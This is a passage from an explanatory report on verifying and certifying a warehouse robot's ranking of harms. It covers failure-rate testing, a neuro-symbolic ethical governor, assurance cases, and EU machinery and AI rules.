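The same formula works for hours of operation. To show that a robot has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, the limit for performance level d, a maker needs about three million hours without a dangerous failure. One robot running 6,000 hours a year would take 500 years to reach that total, and a fleet of 100 would take five. A single failure would raise the total to about 4.7 million hours. For level e, the required hours and years are ten times higher. Strictly, the count starts again whenever the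 maker changes the model.

A model that passed all 12,279 planning tasks could still fail in one of every 4,100 dangerous situations. If a robot met one such situation an hour, that failure rate would be about 240 times the limit for level d.

This comparison is rough, partly because makers of safety functions calculate the functions' failure rates from component data instead of waiting for three million hours. A neural network has no equivalent data. Jindal and colleagues name the machinery reliability standards as a goal that models have not yet met.

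Many of a learned model's mistakes are also systematic faults, so its failure rate depends on how often the scenes that trigger them occur at the site. Three million hours in an empty warehouse at night would prove almost nothing. If a person were in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes of each hour, as in the simulation by Thumm and colleagues, three million hours would include only 115,000 hours with a person in the path.

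The formula assumes independent trials, so a thousand variations of the same aisle don't count as a thousand trials. Scenes produced by one image generator may all leave out the same hazard. Simulation can cheaply supply millions of hours of testing, but those hours are useful evidence only if the simulated people behave enough like real ones.

Other differences make learned models look worse than they are. Benchmark designers choose rare and difficult scenes, so a model that fails 40% of them won't fail 40% of the time in ordinary work. A wrong answer also doesn't injure anyone if a separate protective stop halts the robot.

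### A learned score with a written rule on top

A maker does not need to test the ranking statistically if it keeps the ranking out of the learned model. In this hybrid design, learned software estimates how dangerous each action is, and a small hand-written part applies the rules to those estimates.

Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, built a simple version for robot arms. They trained a small language model on short descriptions of morally acceptable and unacceptable actions. Given a written description of the robot's task, it estimates the probability $p$ that the task is unsafe. The governor combines this with two measures of how uncertain and how spread out the model's probabilities are:

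$$R = 0.6p + 0.2U + 0.2V$$

Here $U$ is one minus the larger of the two probabilities (safe and unsafe), and $V$ is their variance. The arm carries out the task if $R$ is below a threshold and otherwise moves to a safe pose. The governor applies one threshold and has no ranking.

With only two categories, $R$ always rises when $p$ rises, so any threshold on $R$ is equivalent to a threshold on $p$, despite the extra terms. For example, $R = 0.4$ corresponds to $p = 0.5$. $R$ also can't exceed about 0.7. The paper doesn't specify the threshold, and if a maker assumed that the scale ran to 1 and set it at 0.75, the governor would never intervene.

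An engineer can prove in a few lines that the arm carries out a task only when $R$ is below the threshold. Only testing can show whether $R$ reflects the real danger, and the results are poor. The model labelled 419 of 1,285 unacceptable cases as acceptable, and 324 of 1,497 acceptable cases as unacceptable. Its error on new examples grew during training, which the researchers recognise as overfitting. A governor that misses about a third of unacceptable cases isn't a conservative safety filter, although the researchers say the results fit that purpose.

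The researchers tested the governor on text and simulated tasks. It doesn't use cameras or distance sensors, so the command "move the crate to the shelf" gets the same score whether or not someone is standing in front of the shelf. They intend it to supplement physical safety controls and plan to add vision and proximity sensing.

The warehouse robot could divide the work in the same way for its full ranking. Learned models would estimate contact injury and remaining danger for each candidate action, ordinary code would score disobedience and damage, and the verified decision module would compare the actions rule by rule. The existing proof would cover the module whatever scores it received. The assessor could then measure the errors in each score separately, and would no longer need to test whether a neural network follows the ranking.

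The module can pick dangerous actions much more often than the scorer misjudges individual ones. Suppose the planner offers one safe action and five dangerous ones, and the scorer gives a dangerous action a perfect safety score a third of the time. If the errors are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one dangerous action looks perfectly safe. That action then ties with the safe one on the first two rules and is chosen if it is more obedient. In practice, errors about the same scene would often coincide, which would lower the figure, but the assessor should still measure how often the module picks a dangerous action.

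## Assembling the evidence and having it assessed

By this stage, the maker of the warehouse robot has a risk assessment, test reports on the protective stop, a proof about the decision module, error rates for any learned scores, and runtime monitors. None of these alone shows that the robot is acceptably safe, so the maker has to combine them in an assurance case. This is a structured argument that starts from one claim about a stated use, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater inspection vehicle whose developers used Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links each claim to the claims and evidence beneath it.

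### An assurance case for the warehouse robot

The top claim might be that the robot is acceptably safe for moving crates in this warehouse, at up to 0.5 m/s, near trained adult staff. The claim is limited to that building, speed and group of people because the evidence covers only those. Farrell and colleagues find that most autonomous systems in use are reliable only within such limits, and consider them a reasonable way to make certification feasible.

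| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The risk assessment covers the hazards in this building | Site assessment, including rescue movements; review with staff |
| 2. The safety functions and physical limits keep risk tolerable whatever action the decision module picks | Failure rates, measured stopping distances, contact tests on the arm |
| 3. The decision module cannot disable or delay a safety function | Separate hardware; tests with deliberate software faults |
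| 4. The decision module follows the approved ranking | Proof; checks on deliberately broken versions; digital signature |
| 5. The ranking suits this use | Independently written violation measures; tests for circles and cut-offs; staff review of decisions |
| 6. The evidence stays valid in service | Runtime monitors, logs and rules for updates |

In this design, the certified claims depend on the safety functions, and the ranking governs only the choices those functions leave open. An assessor can check this by removing claims 4 and 5. If the top claim still follows, nobody's safety depends on the ranking. If it doesn't, the ranking is part of a safety function, and the maker has to assess it as one.

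The words "whatever action" make claim 2 demanding. A protective stop would not prevent the robot from parking across a fire exit, so the maker would need another limit, such as a zone the robot physically cannot enter. The claim also has to cover movements the ranking selects for good reasons, such as driving between a worker and the edge of the loading bay.

If the maker wants to advertise that the robot prevents falls, the argument needs a separate branch for that claim. The evidence would have to show how often the robot detects someone in danger, how often it arrives in time, and how many false alarms it raises. The branch would fail with the present design because the protective stop can block the rescue.

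### Joining proofs and tests in one argument

Combining different kinds of evidence to support one claim is still an unsolved problem. Farrell and colleagues' review, which came out of a week-long workshop in June 2024 with 30 participants and 11 case studies, concludes that the assurance of autonomous systems remains unresolved. Its open questions include whether different verification methods give different levels of confidence, whether anyone can calculate an overall level, and how formal and informal results can support a single defensible argument.

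The evidence for the warehouse robot is hard to combine because it comes in different forms. The proof about the decision module gives a yes or no answer for a model, the stop has a rate of dangerous failures per hour, and the learned scores have an error rate per test scene. No formula turns these into one probability that the robot is safe, and a maker who reports such a number should have to explain how they got it.

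An assessor can check whether the pieces of evidence fit together. Farrell and colleagues suggest describing each part of a system by what it assumes and what it guarantees, then verifying each part with the method that suits it best. Suppose the robot's safety margin assumes that position data are at most 0.1 seconds old, while the camera supplier guarantees only 0.12 seconds. Both documents may be correct, but the argument fails because the guarantee is weaker than the assumption. At a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, the extra delay lets a person move about 3 centimetres farther than the margin allows.

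One of the workshop's case studies is a robot arm for catching space debris. Its developers wrote 20 requirements, proved some properties of the software, and ran monitors in simulation and on a physical testbed. Some requirements that looked satisfactory in simulation did not allow for the limits of the hardware. For the same reason, claim 2 needs stopping distances measured on the warehouse floor with a full load.

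### Two certificate statements

An independent body could support a statement like this with the evidence in the table:

> We certify that the protective stop of robot W2, running software 4.1, meets performance level d at speeds up to 0.5 m/s on the site described in the attached report. Given valid scores for a finite, non-empty list of actions, the robot's decision module selects an action that no other action on the list beats under ranking R7. This certificate does not cover the accuracy of the scores, the choice of ranking R7, or the rescue of people from other hazards.

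No evidence so far could support this one:

> We certify that robot W2 is ethical. Its mathematically proven priorities guarantee that it will never injure a person or leave one in danger.

The proof doesn't cover the cameras or the protective stop, so it cannot support either promise. The word "ethical" doesn't specify any requirement to certify against. The statement also has no version numbers, so it would look just as valid after an update that swapped the first two rules.

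A less obvious mistake would be to write that the robot's "harm-avoidance ranking meets performance level d". The level applies to the scanner, controller and brakes that carry out the stop. Applying it to the ranking would imply that the robot chooses wrongly less than once in a million hours, which nobody has measured.

### Who can assess each claim

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, makers assess most machinery themselves. If a product is not on a special list, its maker checks the design and production, then signs a declaration of conformity, taking legal responsibility for the product's compliance.

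For some listed products, the maker must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated to assess whether products conform with EU law. If a notified body took part, its identification number must follow the CE mark, the symbol a maker uses to indicate conformity. A CE mark without a number on a robot means that only the maker has declared that it conforms.

Test houses can measure stopping distances and contact forces, and check a scanner against its standard. They may have nobody who can tell whether a temporal-logic formula matches its English description, so the proof in claim 4 may need a specialist reviewer. For claim 5, engineers can show that a ranking contains no cycles, but the people who bear the risk can judge at least as well whether rescue should rank below avoiding injury.

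Several standards deal with autonomous or ethical behaviour, without settling that last question:

- UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 and written mainly for driverless vehicles, requires the maker to build an assurance case. It leaves the ethical aspects of a product's behaviour outside its scope.
- BS 8611, a British guide from 2016, helps designers identify ethical harms from robots and reduce the risk of them. Fisher and colleagues note that it covers safe design, protective measures and information for users, much as machinery standards do for physical harm.
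- The IEEE 7000 series comes from an international engineering association. Fisher and colleagues list projects on a process for handling ethical concerns during design (7000), measurable levels of transparency (7001) and fail-safe mechanisms (7009).

A maker could use the IEEE 7000 process to choose its ranking, and an assessor could check that it did. Two makers could both follow the process properly and still rank injury and rescue in opposite orders. The transparency standard suits a ranking well because the decision module can record which rule settled each choice, but a robot can meet that standard and still have bad priorities.

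Neither these standards nor the Machinery Regulation provides for a certificate that a ranking is right. At most, an assessor could state that the ranking agrees with one that someone else has published and defended, such as a regulator's partial ranking.

China may produce more detailed rules for humanoid robots. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports on a draft guideline from the country's industry ministry, which was open for comment from 25 August to 23 September. The draft aims for at least 100 key standards by 2028, with more than 200 companies applying them. The standards would cover testing, grades of capability, unique identifiers for robots, safety governance, ethical requirements and social-impact assessments. Xinhua's report doesn't mention any ranking of harms, but the ethics standards are still to be written, so their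 content remains open.

### A framework based on human licences

Fisher and colleagues proposed dividing an autonomous system into three layers to decide what an assessor should examine. The reactions layer handles low-level control, as an autopilot does. The rules layer follows the regulations for normal situations. The principles layer takes over in situations the rules did not anticipate, using general principles that are often ranked by priority.

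In the warehouse robot, wheel control belongs to the first layer, and site rules such as one-way aisles belong to the second. The ranking belongs mainly to the third, although the decision module applies it to every choice and not only to exceptional ones. The division still helps an assessor because each layer suits different evidence, such as physical tests for the wheels and a proof for explicit priorities.

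To find the requirements, Fisher and colleagues start with the licence that a human needs for the same job. They look at what the licence tests, the assumptions about people behind it, which laws apply and when breaking them is justified, and the assumptions about the operator built into the equipment. In one of their examples, a drone is about to crash, and its human operator should know that entering a forbidden but empty area is better than staying out and crashing among people.

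The human job closest to the warehouse robot's is driving a forklift. A forklift driving test might cover site rules and load handling. It probably would not test whether the driver notices a grinding noise or would damage a crate to avoid hitting a colleague, because examiners assume that a competent adult would do both. The robot's maker has to write both down as requirements.

Fisher and colleagues also want regulators to specify how much work a system must do. An air traffic control system could keep planes apart by grounding all of them. To prevent the warehouse robot from meeting its safety requirements by standing still, the specification should also require, say, 20 deliveries an hour under normal conditions.

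The framework is a proposal to regulators and does not itself provide certification. Fisher and colleagues point out that existing certification often assumes that hazards are finite in number, that engineers can identify them beforehand, and that they won't change during the system's life. Robots that learn or work in unpredictable places undermine all three assumptions. A fixed ranking avoids one source of change, because the robot cannot learn new priorities, but the building and the people in it can still change.

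### Whether EU law requires a third party

The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. ISO 10218 was listed under the directive, so the robot's maker should check which standards the EU has listed under the regulation.

The Regulation requires a notified body to assess six categories of product. Two of them concern "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensures a safety function. One covers safety components sold separately, and the other covers systems built into a machine. For a built-in system, the requirement applies only to the system itself.

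A fixed, hand-written ranking does not fall in this class because it uses no machine learning and does not evolve. Other provisions may apply, depending on how the maker sells the ranking and relies on it.

| Part of the robot | Place in the Regulation's lists | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written ranking built into the robot | Unlisted | The maker |
| Ranking sold separately as a logic unit that ensures a safety function | Annex I, Part B | The maker, if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |
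| Scanner sold separately to detect people | Annex I, Part B | As for the logic unit |
| Self-evolving machine learning that ensures a safety function | Annex I, Part A | A notified body |
| Learned scores with no safety function | Unlisted | The maker |

The second row matters because the published contents of the robot standards include no clause on ranking harms, so a company that sold a ranking as a safety product would probably lack a suitable standard and need a notified body. Software alone may not count as a "logic unit", however, because the Regulation lists logic units and safety software separately among its examples of safety components, and only logic units appear in Part B.

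The fourth row depends on what "self-evolving" means. A neural network that keeps learning in the warehouse clearly fits, but one that the maker trains once and then freezes may not, because its behaviour no longer evolves. Intertek (2025), a test house, points out that the Regulation gives no explicit technical definition. A copy of its article on a site run by Cristal Standards (2025) favours a reading based on capability, in which the timing of the learning doesn't matter. The law firm Gowling WLG goes further in *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) and expects compulsory third-party certification for any machinery that uses machine learning for safety functions. The legal text is narrower, so a maker that relies on a frozen network for safety should ask a notified body before choosing self-assessment.

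Gowling WLG also reports that the British government will continue to accept CE-marked machinery in Great Britain and plans similar rules of its own.

Some of the Regulation's safety requirements affect a ranking regardless of who assesses it. Nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once it has received a stop command, so a ranking that cancels a protective stop to attempt a rescue would be hard to justify. The control system must block any change to settings or rules that could create a hazard, whether the machine or an operator makes the change. The robot must be able to show at any time which safety-relevant software it is running. It must also keep a log of interventions and new versions of safety software for five years after each upload.

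Self-evolving machinery must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and keep data on its software's safety-related decisions for a year. Where relevant, it must tell operators in understandable terms what it is going to do and why. A ranking makes it easier to explain why, because the robot can name the rule that determined its action.

### The AI omnibus and the dispute over it

Until this year, AI in machinery was also due to come under the high-risk rules of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's first annex. According to a memorandum on the Northern Ireland Assembly's website, the high-risk requirements will no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Machinery Regulation will contain them instead.

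The European Commission has to write those requirements in delegated acts, detailed rules that it adopts under powers from the main law. These rules must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until machinery has its own AI standards, makers can show conformity by following those written for the AI Act.

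The argument for the change is that two laws would otherwise have covered the same machine. The omnibus cites possible overlaps and the particular nature of the machinery sector, and aims for a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk body, expects that makers will not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the Act. A legal summary on Mondaq describes overlapping obligations as a recurring industry concern.

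The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) disagrees. In an article for Social Europe, it describes a forklift whose AI is supposed to brake for people. A colleague steps out from behind boxes, the AI fails to detect them, and the driver brakes just in time. No record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The ETUC objects that the change leaves machinery without AI-specific obligations until 2028, and that nobody knows how completely the Commission will transfer them. It argues that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, and that standards can explain a legal duty but cannot create one.

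Machinery would have waited until 2 August 2028 even if it had stayed in Section A, because the omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products to that date. This weakens the complaint about the wait. The ETUC's concern that the Commission could be late or leave something out is stronger, because the Act's own rules would no longer apply automatically. Delays are quite likely. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had by then published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI.

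The ETUC also fears a narrower definition of "safety component" that would leave out systems like the forklift's brakes. The final text still includes any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety. But as the ETUC notes, a safety component is high-risk under the Act only if the product needs third-party assessment. If "self-evolving" excludes frozen networks, an AI braking system that no longer learns could be exempt from both assessment by a notified body and the new AI requirements.

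The forklift's missing record is partly a separate problem. The Machinery Regulation will require self-evolving safety software to keep decision data, but only so that national authorities can request it when checking conformity. That provision gives the driver and the safety representative no right to the data. A warehouse buying a robot can ask for the purchase contract to include access to the logs.

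The omnibus changes little for the fixed ranking. The AI Act can cover some software that doesn't learn, and the omnibus includes a category for symbolic AI and expert systems. But a ranking built into the robot doesn't need third-party assessment, so it wouldn't count as high-risk under the test the ETUC describes.

### When the ranking or the software changes

Under the Machinery Regulation, a change is a "substantial modification" if the maker did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires either new protective devices that alter the safety control system or new measures for stability or strength. Anyone who makes such a change in the course of business takes on the maker's duties, including a new conformity assessment.

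Suppose the warehouse hires a contractor to double the robot's speed, which requires another scanner connected to the safety controller. The contractor becomes the manufacturer of the modified robot. Now suppose a supervisor finds a way to loosen the contact-injury cut-off, which the maker should have locked, by a factor of ten. This could expose staff to more risk, but it may not count as a substantial modification if it requires no new protective device or stability measure. The legal definition is therefore a poor guide to when the assurance case needs attention.

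An update the maker planned also falls outside the definition, but the maker remains responsible and must keep its declaration of conformity up to date. Farrell and colleagues warn that a change in the system or its surroundings can invalidate earlier verification by breaking the assumptions it relied on. They recommend dividing the evidence into parts, so that a change to one part doesn't require repeating everything.

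| Change | Evidence that can remain | Evidence to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Two rules swap places | General proof of the filtering code, stop tests | Tests of the ranking, staff review, risk assessment of new movements |
| A new violation measure or cut-off | The same | Independent review of the measure, tests around the cut-off, expected injuries per year |
| New comparison code | Tests of the ranking on a spreadsheet | Proof and checks on broken versions |
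| A retrained model for danger scores | Proof about the decision module | Error rates, starting from zero |
| A slower camera or computer | Proof about the decision module | Delay, safety margins, separation distance |
| Higher speed or heavier loads | Proof about the decision module | Stopping distances, contact tests, required performance level |
| Visitors in the aisles | Proof about the decision module | Risk assessment, applicable standards, the top claim itself |

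The proof remains valid after most of these changes because it covers so little of the robot. After the change in the first row, it remains valid only if it holds for any order of rules and the program reads the order from a file. Model checking done for one particular order would need repeating.

Before installing a new ranking, the maker can run it on decisions the robots have already logged, without letting it control anything. If the new ranking would have chosen differently in 340 of 200,000 recorded situations, staff and the assessor can review all 340. They can't tell from the old log what would have happened after a different choice, and it may contain few emergencies, so the maker should add the invented dangerous scenes from the original tests. The new version needs its own signature and a new certificate number, because the old certificate names ranking R7.
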